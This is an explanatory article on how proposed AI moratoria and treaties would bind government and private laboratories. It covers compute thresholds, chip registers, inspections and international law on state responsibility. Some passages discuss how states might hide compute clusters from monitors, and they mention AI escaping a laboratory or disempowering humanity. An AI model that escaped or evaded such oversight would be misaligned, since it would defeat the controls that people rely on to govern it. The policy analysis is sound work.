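# Government and private laboratories under an AI moratorium

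## Which laboratories an AI ban would reach, and who owns them

An AI moratorium bans certain kinds of artificial intelligence training and research for a set time or until stated conditions are met. Its advocates mostly fear superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at every cognitive task and that humans might be unable to control. No treaty imposing a moratorium is known to be in force, but drafts exist. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) draws on principles from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a longer text written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit.

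States own laboratories, as companies do, so a state that agreed to an AI moratorium would have to enforce it on its own sites. Debate about a moratorium usually focuses on a handful of companies. Whether a state would hold its own sites to the same standard as private ones depends first on what the ban forbids and where that work is done.

### What a moratorium would forbid

The main target is the training run, in which computers adjust a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves. Scher and colleagues define the term broadly to include pre-training, when a model first learns from a very large body of data, and the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow.

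The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. The draft by Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 FLOP (a one followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. A tighter limit of 10^23 would apply to further training of existing models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for its R1 model and OpenAI used about 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, both several times the main limit. By the draft's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025.

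Scher and colleagues treat these figures as best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so computation serves as a stand-in. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes the threshold as an "initial filter" for risky models. It also records a dispute over whether to count only pre-training or also the computation that developers spend on later improving and running the model. The choice could determine whether a ban reaches an agency that further trains a company's finished model for its own purposes.

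Hardware needs a different unit because chips are measured by their speed, not by the total computation used in a run. An H100-equivalent is computing capacity equal to that of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that performs up to 989 trillion operations a second at the precision common in AI work. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues therefore propose that any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents be kept in a declared and monitored facility. This threshold is low enough to cover a well-funded university department, as well as every supercomputer.

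A cap on computation would weaken over time if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^23 in about two years. Their draft would therefore also forbid or control research into stronger general training methods, ways of spreading a training run across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed.

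Such a moratorium would reach both data centres and research groups. A data centre is a large building full of specialised chips, and it uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. A research group may need little more than a few able people and a modest amount of computer time. Scher and colleagues put the number of people with the relevant skills at thousands or tens of thousands. A research group can work at a university, a company or a weapons laboratory, and the data centre it uses may belong to someone else. For example, companies rent chips from cloud providers, and university scientists use government supercomputers. The building, the chips and the staff can each have a different owner or employer, and a fourth party may have ordered the run.

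### The kinds of owner

A government laboratory is a research site that the state owns, even if another organization runs it. A private laboratory belongs to a company or another non-state body. Several arrangements fall within or between these categories.

| Kind of laboratory | Example | Who owns it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Private shareholders and a non-profit foundation | The company |
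| University | Princeton, which announced a cluster of 300 H100 chips in 2024 | A private university | The university |
| Government agency | National Energy Technology Laboratory | The US Department of Energy | Federal employees |
| Contractor-operated national laboratory | Los Alamos National Laboratory | The US Department of Energy | Triad National Security, a body set up by two universities and the research organisation Battelle |
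| State-owned firm | China Telecom, developer of the TeleChat models | The Chinese state, through a majority holding | The firm's management |
| State-funded institute | Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, developer of the InternLM models | A public research institute with government backing | The institute |

Los Alamos National Laboratory is hard to classify as either government or private. The federal government owns the land and buildings, and the work includes designing nuclear weapons, but a contractor, Triad, employs the scientists. Contractors run sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories this way. A ban on "companies" might cover Triad but not the government that directs it, while a ban on "government agencies" could miss Triad's staff. The trade outlet ExecutiveGov's page *How Will the Pentagon Accelerate AI Adoption in the Military?* lists a plan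 by the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department's weapons arm, to build two supercomputers at Los Alamos with HPE and Nvidia.

China has the same mixture in different proportions. China Telecom is a state-controlled company that sells phone contracts. The Shanghai laboratory publishes models and papers much as a university would. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund. China Telecom would count as a company under a rule based on legal form, but as part of the state under a rule based on controlling ownership. Universities are also hard to classify in many countries, including the United States, because some are private foundations and others are public bodies.

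### Private firms at the frontier, states building capacity

State programmes developed nuclear weapons. In the Manhattan Project, the US government owned the laboratory at Los Alamos and the production plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and hired contractors such as DuPont and the University of California to run them. The Soviet state owned its entire programme. Governments that later negotiated limits on nuclear weapons were therefore negotiating over their own property.

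Companies lead AI development, and governments are largely their customers. Scher and colleagues describe most data centres as private commercial facilities and expect that a private company, perhaps in partnership with government agencies, would be the one to build superintelligence. They also judge that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025. This is an informed guess, and secret facilities are hard to rule out, but US military procurement supports it. The Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) ordered the department's AI office to deploy the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. The department would have little reason to hurry if it had better models of its own.

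The US government has nonetheless begun to build a shared computing platform for AI. On 24 November 2025 Donald Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025), an order that compares the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. It puts the Energy Department in charge of the platform, which is to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud services and government scientific data. The platform must be capable of "large-scale model training". Its users are to train foundation models for scientific fields (general models that others can adapt to particular tasks) and build AI agents that automate parts of research. The target date for a first working demonstration on at least one scientific problem was 21 August 2026, 270 days after the order was signed.

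The platform spans all 17 national laboratories, and the department announced agreements with 24 outside organisations on 18 December 2025, according to *DOE's 'Genesis Mission' Enlists AI to Double U.S. Research Productivity* (Power Magazine). Civilian laboratories take part, including the particle-physics centre Fermilab, which describes its role in *US Department of Energy launches 'Genesis Mission' to transform American science* (2025). The order also includes national security sites and private companies. This mix matters more for a moratorium than the size of the machines, because the same platform may serve a physicist, a weapons designer and a corporate partner, and a clause that exempted "military" computing could exempt much other work too. Much of what the order describes might be lawful even under a strict ban, since models for a single scientific field resemble the narrow applications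 that Scher and colleagues would leave alone. The order gives no FLOP figures, so nobody can tell how many of its training runs would exceed a cap.

The Pentagon's strategy came next. It was one of three memoranda dated 9 January 2026 that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth presented in a speech three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). It sets up seven priority projects, including a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with and against AI, and a service that offers commercial models to three million military and civilian staff. Hegseth promised substantial spending on computing, technical standards for new secure data centres and use of the Genesis platform. He also told his commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what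 an AI system does and what its makers intend. By May 2026 the open question was how to extend the technology to all three million users, according to Stanley (2026), who testified to the House Armed Services Committee on behalf of the department's AI office.

Most of this is use of AI, which a ban on training would not restrict, so the Pentagon could run existing models throughout a moratorium. A ban would affect the new computing capacity, if the department used it for training, and whatever is in the classified annexes to the strategy.

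A third document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, goes further towards development by the state itself, though it does not prove that any agency is training a frontier model. Agencies should normally adapt commercial or openly available systems. Where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable, they may customise one themselves or "develop AI technologies internally". Officials had 90 days to issue a classified annex and to draw up a plan for computing across the national security agencies, including high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The Energy Department is to apply the Genesis Mission to national security work.

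The government is also gaining control over models it does not own. The memorandum requires agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can switch off or materially alter a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), a review from Fudan University in China, connects that clause to a dispute with Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic had refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models. The Pentagon responded by designating the firm a supply-chain risk, but a federal court blocked the designation. The review also notes May 2026 agreements under which eight AI firms would deploy their systems on the Pentagon's classified networks. Once these privately developed models run on a classified network, neither the public nor a foreign inspector can readily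 see what the military does with them, and further training there would be as hard to observe as training in a state-owned laboratory.

### The political setting in late 2026

A binding ban has little support in the White House. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk asked the industry to slow down; two days later Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to Stanciuc's *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) attributes his stance to rivalry with China and describes a divided Congress. Later that month Trump signed a voluntary accord with six companies that left legislation for later, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). On 30 November Amodei called for a federal law to slow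 development but rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", while two members of Congress pressed their rival bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, Common Dreams reported. Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping have discussed AI and agreed that safety measures are necessary, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* on the Czech news site iDNES.cz, but that is still far from a shared limit on training. In early December, iDNES.cz reported, Trump still maintained that nobody can put a brake on the technology.

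### Four questions for every rule

A future ban, or an older treaty that might serve as its model, can treat government and private laboratories differently at four points. The first is whether it covers the laboratory. A rule for companies may not reach an army research centre, whereas a rule for states may reach everything on their territory. The second is whether the laboratory is released by an exemption, a clause that leaves out a site, an owner or a purpose. The third is whether the state must declare the laboratory, which means reporting it formally to the other parties or to an inspecting body. The fourth is whether inspectors may enter.

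Whether a moratorium covers a laboratory and whether the laboratory must be declared or inspected are separate questions. A government could accept that a cap on training applies to the supercomputers at its weapons laboratory, and claim no exemption for them, but still have no duty to declare the machines or admit an inspector. The other parties would then have to rely on its word and on whatever their intelligence services could find out.

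## What proposed AI bans require of governments and companies

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would bind states as well as the companies and people on their territory. A government would have to cap training at its weapons laboratory, register the chips there, and allow checks inside the buildings. Other proposals are less complete. A 2023 treaty text expressly covers the military but puts off inspection, and two American proposals from late 2026 deal mainly with companies.

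### The state's own promise

Under Article IV(1) of the draft, each party agrees not to carry out training runs above the limits and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to carry them out. The first promise covers ministries, armies and state laboratories, and the second makes the state responsible for companies, universities and individuals. Article VIII(3)(b) imposes the same two duties for banned research, but also requires the state to prevent others from doing it, which takes more than passing a law.

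The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would apply to governments' own AI programmes as well as to companies. If it only obliged states to regulate others, a government could write a strict law for companies and carry on with its own programme. Lawyers use the rules of attribution to decide whether a contractor's staff or a state-owned firm act for the state, but the draft would forbid the training run in either case.

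Governments also could not pay others to do banned research. Article VIII(4) bars parties from funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing it. A defence ministry that hired a foreign company to improve general training methods would therefore break the agreement.

The draft also makes it hard to plead a harmless purpose afterwards, because under Article II(2)(a) anyone who exceeds the limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to create superintelligence. An army that wanted to use 10^25 FLOP to build a better logistics planner would have to explain its purpose and get permission in advance.

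### What the thresholds mean for a government

The limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training matters most to an agency that buys its AI from companies, because it applies to any model that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues think it is too late to stop people from using the many large models whose parameters are already public, but that states can still stop large modifications. The Pentagon could keep using a commercial model that took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train, but could not adapt it with more than 10^23 FLOP of further training.

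Between 10^22 and 10^24, a run is lawful only after several steps:

1. The state reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement. It must hand over all the training code, give supervised access to all the data, and estimate the total FLOP.
2. American and Chinese inspectors come to the site. They check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.
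3. Both countries' inspectors approve the run in writing. Either side may refuse or demand changes.
4. During training, the technical body may ask for copies of the model and may order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

The same procedure applies to a state's own training runs, and it is the draft's most demanding requirement for military laboratories. Unless it had an exception, Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, could train a 10^23 FLOP model of materials only after a Chinese inspector had visited, examined the code and signed off. Inspectors could not remove data or storage devices, and a log would record access to the data. Scher and colleagues say these restrictions should protect classified data, so they evidently expected some of the data to belong to governments.

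Scher and colleagues would let both governments and companies train models without approval if they use less than 10^22 FLOP. They consider models of that size innocuous with current methods, but would keep watching for changes.

### Exceptions for activities

Article IV(4) lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General considers safe. An exception can permit a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision. It can also create a presumption of approval for a run between 10^22 and 10^24.

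These exceptions depend on the activity, so a government hospital and a private one could both apply for them. Scher and colleagues do not list defence or intelligence work, but "other activities" has no fixed boundary, so such work is not ruled out. A defence agency might argue that a model for reading satellite images is as narrow as one for reading X-rays.

The United States and China would ultimately decide whether to allow an exception. They are at first the only members of the Executive Council, which appoints the Director-General, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. Each country could therefore block an exception for the other's military. But the two could also trade exceptions, each allowing the other a military project that it would have refused to a third country, and the other parties would have no veto to stop them. The agreement's text contains no government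 exemption, and such a trade is the most likely way for one to be introduced.

The council also controls lasting changes to the thresholds. The Director-General may change them immediately when delay would create a security risk, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

### Registers and private owners

Article V requires each state to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents within 120 days and place it in a declared facility. The state must submit a register of the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where they exist, and update it at least every 90 days. It must give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for approval. A broken chip counts as working until the technical body certifies its destruction.

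Chips count together under the rule if they are in the same place, if fast connections link them, or if they work jointly on one task, so splitting up a cluster does not avoid the rule. The rule covers the supercomputers at national laboratories, whether or not anyone uses them for AI.

Owners would keep their chips, and a company's large data centre could stay where it is as long as inspectors could monitor it. The owner of a smaller cluster might have to move the chips into a larger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. In the United States, Scher and colleagues suggest, the government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation. They also note that another agreement might treat AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they pose. That could be counterproductive if military sites received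 lighter checks.

Ministries and companies have the same duty to declare their chips, but the duty is easier to enforce against companies. Officials searching for private chips can demand reports, check sales records, interview technicians and send in the police. To reveal a secret government cluster, those officials would have to expose their own government. Scher and colleagues concede that consolidation may not give enough assurance if a country deliberately undermines its own search. They name covert projects backed by member states and countries that never join as the two main threats to the agreement.

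The proposals rely on other states' intelligence services and challenge inspections, and on tracking new chips from the factory to a declared cluster. This tracking would make it much harder for an intelligence agency to buy chips secretly once the agreement was in force, but would do less about chips the agency already had.

### Lighter checks at sensitive sites

The technical body would continuously check how the chips in every declared cluster are used. It could use resident inspectors, sealed cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or devices on the chips. It could also ask the operator to declare each computing job and then rerun some of them to check the declarations.

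Article VII(5) allows monitoring methods to differ from site to site, depending on how likely the chips are to be used for AI work and how sensitive the facility is for national security. A sensitive site might have more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security during their visits. The ban on training still applies there.

One reason to monitor some data centres more closely than others is that a data centre that used to train frontier models is better equipped to break the ban than one that forecasts the weather. Another is that armies and intelligence agencies, some of which own large computers unrelated to AI, may not want any monitoring. Scher and colleagues hope that less intrusive checks would make the agreement acceptable to them, but admit that different treatment could damage the agreement if other parties see it as unfair.

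Some checks reveal little about an agency's work. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one (inference). Slow cables could therefore let an intelligence agency use an existing model while making a large training run impractical. An inspector could, in principle, examine the cables without reading the agency's files. But an agency that says its computer does no AI work would still have to prove it to qualify for lighter checks.

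Under Article VII(3), if the technical body concludes that its methods cannot give enough assurance, the chips must be switched off and stay off under verification, even at a sensitive site. But the draft would let the United States veto a decision to tighten checks at an American intelligence site, and China could do the same for one of its own. A government could therefore resist closer checks on what its other chips were doing, even though a rival's inspector could stop a declared training run at a government laboratory.

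Remote shutdown would cause a separate dispute. The draft lists devices that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. But Trump's national security memorandum bars suppliers from switching off government systems. The US government would be reluctant to share with China a power it refuses to give an American company.

### The 2023 compute cap

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) explicitly covers armed forces. Each state would have to prohibit the "civilian or military development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above 10^24 FLOP. Another clause would ban human-level AI and superintelligence for civilian or military purposes, however little computation they need.

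Miotti's ban on possession and use also goes further than the later draft by Scher and colleagues. Read literally, it would require a defence ministry to give up commercial models it already had if their training exceeded the cap, whereas Scher and colleagues would let the ministry keep running them. Miotti's threshold for regulation is lower too, at 10^21 FLOP. Above it, any developer would have to show that it followed suitable safeguards, such as security requirements and outside audits.

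The 2023 text is weak on inspection. States would report the amount and location of their large concentrations of advanced chips, in a way that allowed others to detect secret facilities. But Miotti gives no number for "large", and states promise only to negotiate in good faith over visits by independent evaluators. They would also have to negotiate the creation of an international agency to verify compliance. A government could therefore sign the treaty and submit a list of its data centres, then delay inspections for years by disputing who may carry them out.

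One reporting clause also applies more easily to private developers than to governments. A state must tell the United Nations Security Council when it suspects that "an individual or group" is building highly dangerous AI. A ministry might count as a group, but a government is unlikely to report its own ministry. Any of the council's five permanent members could also veto any resulting action.

### One exempt laboratory

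Besides carrying out inspections, Miotti's proposed agency would research very powerful AI to learn how to control it. It could lift the cap if it obtained compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The treaty does not make clear whether the agency itself could train models above the cap while gathering that evidence.

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere except at one international laboratory, which they would support jointly. The exemption would depend entirely on who owned and controlled the site. Companies and national governments would both have to stop their own advanced AI development.

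Limiting development to a single laboratory has advantages if the main danger comes from competition. The laboratory could delay a model that looks unsafe without falling behind a rival. States would also have one site to guard instead of dozens, and no country would have to trust another's military programme.

Joint ownership of a laboratory helps much less if nobody knows how to control the technology. Scher and colleagues argue that neither regulators nor an international standards body can yet make advanced AI follow human values. An AI that escaped from a jointly owned laboratory would be as dangerous as one that escaped from a company. Scientists would first have to show that the work could be done safely, and a change of owner would not give them the technical knowledge this requires.

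The two positions therefore differ partly on timing. Scher and colleagues list a globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for ending their moratorium, along with a years-long record of success in alignment research. Under the MAGIC proposal, the joint laboratory would open during the ban and be expected to find the solution. The proposal's supporters can reply that researchers may need advanced systems to study how to control them. Any government that wanted an exemption for its own safety research could make the same argument, and other states would have to decide whether to believe it.

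### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

A national ban faces a different difficulty, because the government that enforces the law may not be subject to it. The most prominent American proposal is a bill that Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic member of the House, introduced in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, proposes that "no person or entity may develop or deploy" superintelligent AI. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models in place.

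The bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, and the summary gives no FLOP limit for it. The term covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

The phrase "no person or entity" does not settle whether the ban covers federal agencies, the armed forces and their contractors. American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute excludes the federal government unless Congress has indicated otherwise. The Supreme Court applied that presumption to the Postal Service in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). "Entity" is broader and could include an agency, depending on how the bill defines it.

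The penalties suggest that the sponsors were thinking of private developers. A company could suffer the "corporate death penalty", lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets, and an individual could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to unaffiliated individuals who break the law recklessly. These penalties are poorly suited to the Department of Energy, and a federal official who ordered a forbidden training run would not clearly belong to either group facing prison.

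The sponsors' public case also concerns private firms. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, quotes his warning against leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". It also compares the bill's prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. American law forbids private individuals from building nuclear weapons, while the government designs its own at Los Alamos. A ban on superintelligence that copied this model would leave the government as the only lawful developer.

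A ban would probably be easier to enforce against contractors than against the agencies that employ them. Triad, which runs Los Alamos, is a legal entity separate from the government and could lose its authorisation. But it would have a strong defence if a federal department had ordered the work under a lawful programme. Only a clause that names federal agencies and their contractors would remove the doubt about whether the ban binds them.

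The bill remained in committee in the autumn. Its chances may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects that change to alter the debate on regulation, even if the White House remains unenthusiastic. The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Foreign governments would have little reason to sign one that left American military laboratories free to continue.

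### Amodei's rules for companies

Dario Amodei's outline of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), would allow development to continue under legal controls. It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a pace of development tied to safety. Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company and have much the same access as its staff.

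InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, describes limits on model training proposed by the head of Anthropic. Risk assessments would cover internal training and use as well as public release. State agencies or licensed outside bodies would carry out the mandatory tests. A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve its successors. The authorities could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits and protections had not kept pace. Federal law would set a minimum, and American states could go further.

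These duties appear to fall on companies. Common Dreams describes assessments before "companies" train models and safety thresholds they must meet. Parekh (2026) refers to law for "frontier AI companies" in *AI*, a newsletter post about the essay. Amodei himself writes of companies taking in embedded evaluators. In these accounts, government agencies test other people's models and decide whether to stop them. The accounts describe no matching duty for a national laboratory or an army that trains its own models.

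The difference between the rules for companies and for agencies could become important as agencies adapt commercial models. Anthropic would have to assess the risks of training a new version of Claude, but an agency that then trained the model further on a classified network might not have to assess the risks of that training or admit outside evaluators. If the waiting period applied only to companies, a government laboratory could also use a new model immediately to help develop its successor. Amodei could remove this difference by applying the rules to every developer whose models exceed a certain level of ability.

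Amodei's outline also rests on a view of risk that Scher and colleagues reject. He believes that developers can build AI safely and that the danger depends heavily on how they do it. According to Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object that scientists and regulators cannot reliably judge what a model might do in future. If they are right, official approval would offer little protection, and a government would be no better at approving its own models than a company's.

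Anthropic may not push hard for the outline. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, points out that the only federal bill the company had backed would have limited the government's power to block dangerous models. Amodei has since promised to make legislation based on the five principles one of his priorities.

### One cluster with four possible owners

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming the chips work at 8-bit precision, a fast but coarse number format, and achieve half their maximum speed. Under the same assumptions, 1,600 chips would take about a week and would cost about $50 million at the draft's 2025 price. The 300 chips that Princeton announced would take about 39 days.

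Suppose that the owner of 1,600 chips plans a new training run slightly above 10^24 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the four questions have these answers:

| Owner | Does the ban cover it? | Is it exempt? | Must the state declare the cluster? | May inspectors enter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yes, as an entity in the state's jurisdiction | Only if the technical body approves the activity | Yes | Yes, with continuous checks |
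| Contractor-operated national laboratory | Yes, whether the work counts as the state's or the contractor's | Only if the technical body approves the activity | Yes | Yes, perhaps with limited access to sensitive areas |
| Intelligence agency | Yes, as part of the state | Only if the technical body approves the activity | Yes | Yes, but probably with more automated checks and less foreign access |
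| University | Yes, whether public or private | Only if the technical body approves the activity | Yes | Yes, with continuous checks |

All four owners would have to cancel the run unless they obtained an exception. Their positions would differ more once they used the chips for something else. The company and the university could expect ordinary monitoring. The national laboratory might persuade the technical body to keep foreign inspectors away from weapons work, and the intelligence agency would have an even stronger case for limiting inspectors' access.

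The intelligence agency would also have the best chance of keeping the cluster off the register. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but are unsure whether they could find one with 1,000. A cluster of 1,600 is close to that smaller size, so it might also escape detection. It would reach 10^22 FLOP, the threshold for requiring approval, in less than two hours, so an inspector who arrived the next day would be too late to prevent this.

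Miotti's treaty would forbid all four owners to carry out the training run, and it would require the state to report the cluster if it counted as a large concentration of chips. None of the owners would have to admit an inspector until states had agreed on a procedure for inspections.

The Sanders and Casar bill would not necessarily stop the run, because its permanent ban depends on what the model can do. If the ban or the temporary pause applied to the model, the bill would cover the company, almost certainly the private university, and probably the contractor at the national laboratory. It is uncertain whether the bill would cover the intelligence agency, because that depends on whether its definition of "entity" includes the federal government. The new regulator would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, but its right to enter a classified site is equally uncertain.

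Amodei's outline would probably impose no requirements on the run, even at the company. Dozens of models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, so a run of that size would no longer be near the frontier. If the company had a far larger cluster, it would have to conduct a risk assessment and admit evaluators. The university would have those duties only if the law treated it as a frontier developer, and the accounts of the outline don't indicate that they would apply to the national laboratory or the intelligence agency.

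## How a treaty between states binds government and private laboratories

A treaty binds the states that join it. It does not normally create duties for companies or scientists, so an AI moratorium would reach private laboratories through the laws and officials of the states that host them. A government laboratory is part of a state, so if an army and a company each carried out the same forbidden training run, the other parties to the treaty would have a simpler case against the army's government than against the company's.

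This result follows from the law of state responsibility. The International Law Commission, a group of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, set out the rules in its *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). The articles are not a treaty, but most of them reflect customary law, which binds every state. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own, whether an action or a failure to act, breaks one of its international obligations.

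### Whose acts count as the state's

Attribution is the legal test of whether an act counts as the act of a state. Five of the Commission's articles do most of the work for laboratories:

| Article | Whose acts count as the state's | Example under an AI ban |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any organ of the state, at any level of government | An army research centre trains a forbidden model |
| 5 | A body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, when it does so | A private firm with legal powers to inspect data centres lets a forbidden run continue |
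| 7 | An organ or an empowered body that exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions | The army centre trains the model against the minister's orders |
| 8 | People who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control | A company carries out a run that a ministry ordered |
| 11 | Anyone whose conduct the state acknowledges and adopts as its own | A government takes over a company's forbidden run and continues it |

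Article 4 covers regional and local government as well as national government. In 1999 the International Court of Justice told the United States to do everything it could to delay an execution in Arizona, and held that Arizona's governor had to act in line with the country's international obligations. The same reasoning would apply to a supercomputer owned by a California state agency, and the federal government could not defend itself by claiming that it had no power over the agency.

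Under Article 3 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state cannot use a gap in its own legislation to excuse a treaty breach. If the United States joined a treaty that covered federal agencies, it could not defend a prohibited training run at a national laboratory by arguing that the Sanders and Casar bill may not cover them. Giving the laboratory its own legal personality and budget would not help either, because international law treats all the organs of a state as one.

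Article 5 treats a company's conduct as the state's only when the company is exercising governmental authority. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards arrest someone, but not when it sells tickets. This is true whether the company is privately or state owned. Training a language model is usually closer to selling tickets than to making an arrest, so Article 5 usually does not cover it.

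China's majority holding in China Telecom would therefore not be enough to make the company's training runs acts of China. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up after the 1979 hostage crisis, heard a similar case after Iran's national oil company took over property belonging to the drilling firm SEDCO. The tribunal did not treat the seizure as Iran's act, because nobody had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. It did treat a company's conduct as the state's where the state had used its shares to obtain a particular result. The parties to an AI ban would have to look for the same kind of evidence, such as a board instruction or a ministry's order.

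Courts disagree about how much control Article 8 requires. The United States financed, trained and supplied the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua in the 1980s. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support but refused to attribute all the rebels' acts to it, which would have required effective control of the particular operations. A tribunal for the wars in Yugoslavia later accepted "overall control" of an armed group as sufficient, although it was deciding individual criminal guilt. The International Court kept to its stricter test in 2007. Under that test, grants, shared staff and numerous contracts would not prove that a company's forbidden run was attributable to a government. The other parties to the treaty would need to show that officials directed the run itself.

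### The duty to prevent

A state can be responsible for a private act it did not order if it had a duty to prevent the act and did too little. In the case of the 1979 seizure of the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice treated the militants' initial attack as private but found Iran in breach because it had failed to protect the building. The court held that the occupation became an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini approved it and decided to continue it.

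A duty to prevent normally requires a state to make a reasonable effort, but not to guarantee success. In its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice held that the Genocide Convention requires a state to use all means reasonably available to it to prevent genocide once it learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. Similar reasoning would probably apply to an AI treaty unless the treaty set a stricter or looser standard.

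A cluster of 1,600 H100 chips needs about a week to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If an army laboratory owns the cluster, the state breaks the ban when the run passes the limit, even if the minister did not know about it. If a company owns it, the state's responsibility depends on what officials did during the week. Suppose an electricity supplier reports an odd rise in demand on the third day. Officials may have met their duty if they send inspectors at once, even if the company finishes the run first, but not if they only file the report.

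Because of this difference, the other parties would also need different evidence in each case. To hold the army's government responsible, they would need evidence of the run and of who carried it out. To hold the company's government responsible, they would also need to know what officials knew and when, and that information is in the government's own files. A state that wanted to break the ban would therefore have some reason to use a laboratory that looked private.

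Drafters can reduce the advantage by replacing a general duty with specific ones. If each state must register and monitor every cluster above a certain size, an unregistered cluster is evidence of a breach even before anyone trains a model on it. A plea of ignorance then helps the state less, because the treaty required it to look for such clusters.

### Clauses that narrow the gap

The Biological Weapons Convention restricts what states do themselves and requires them to stop others from doing the same. Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a summary by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Article IV requires each state to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" such work on its territory or anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative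 (NTI), an American non-profit, reproduces this wording in *BTWC Text*.

A state can prohibit something by passing a law, but preventing it may also require licences, secure storage and police. Article IV does not list the measures, and each state chooses them under its own constitution, so it is hard to say when a state has done too little. The phrase "under its control anywhere" makes clear that the article also covers a state's military laboratories on foreign soil.

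Article III of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids a state to transfer biological weapons to any recipient, but its ban on assistance mentions only help to states, groups of states and international organisations. A government that gave a private firm advice but no materials would therefore more clearly break Article IV than Article III.

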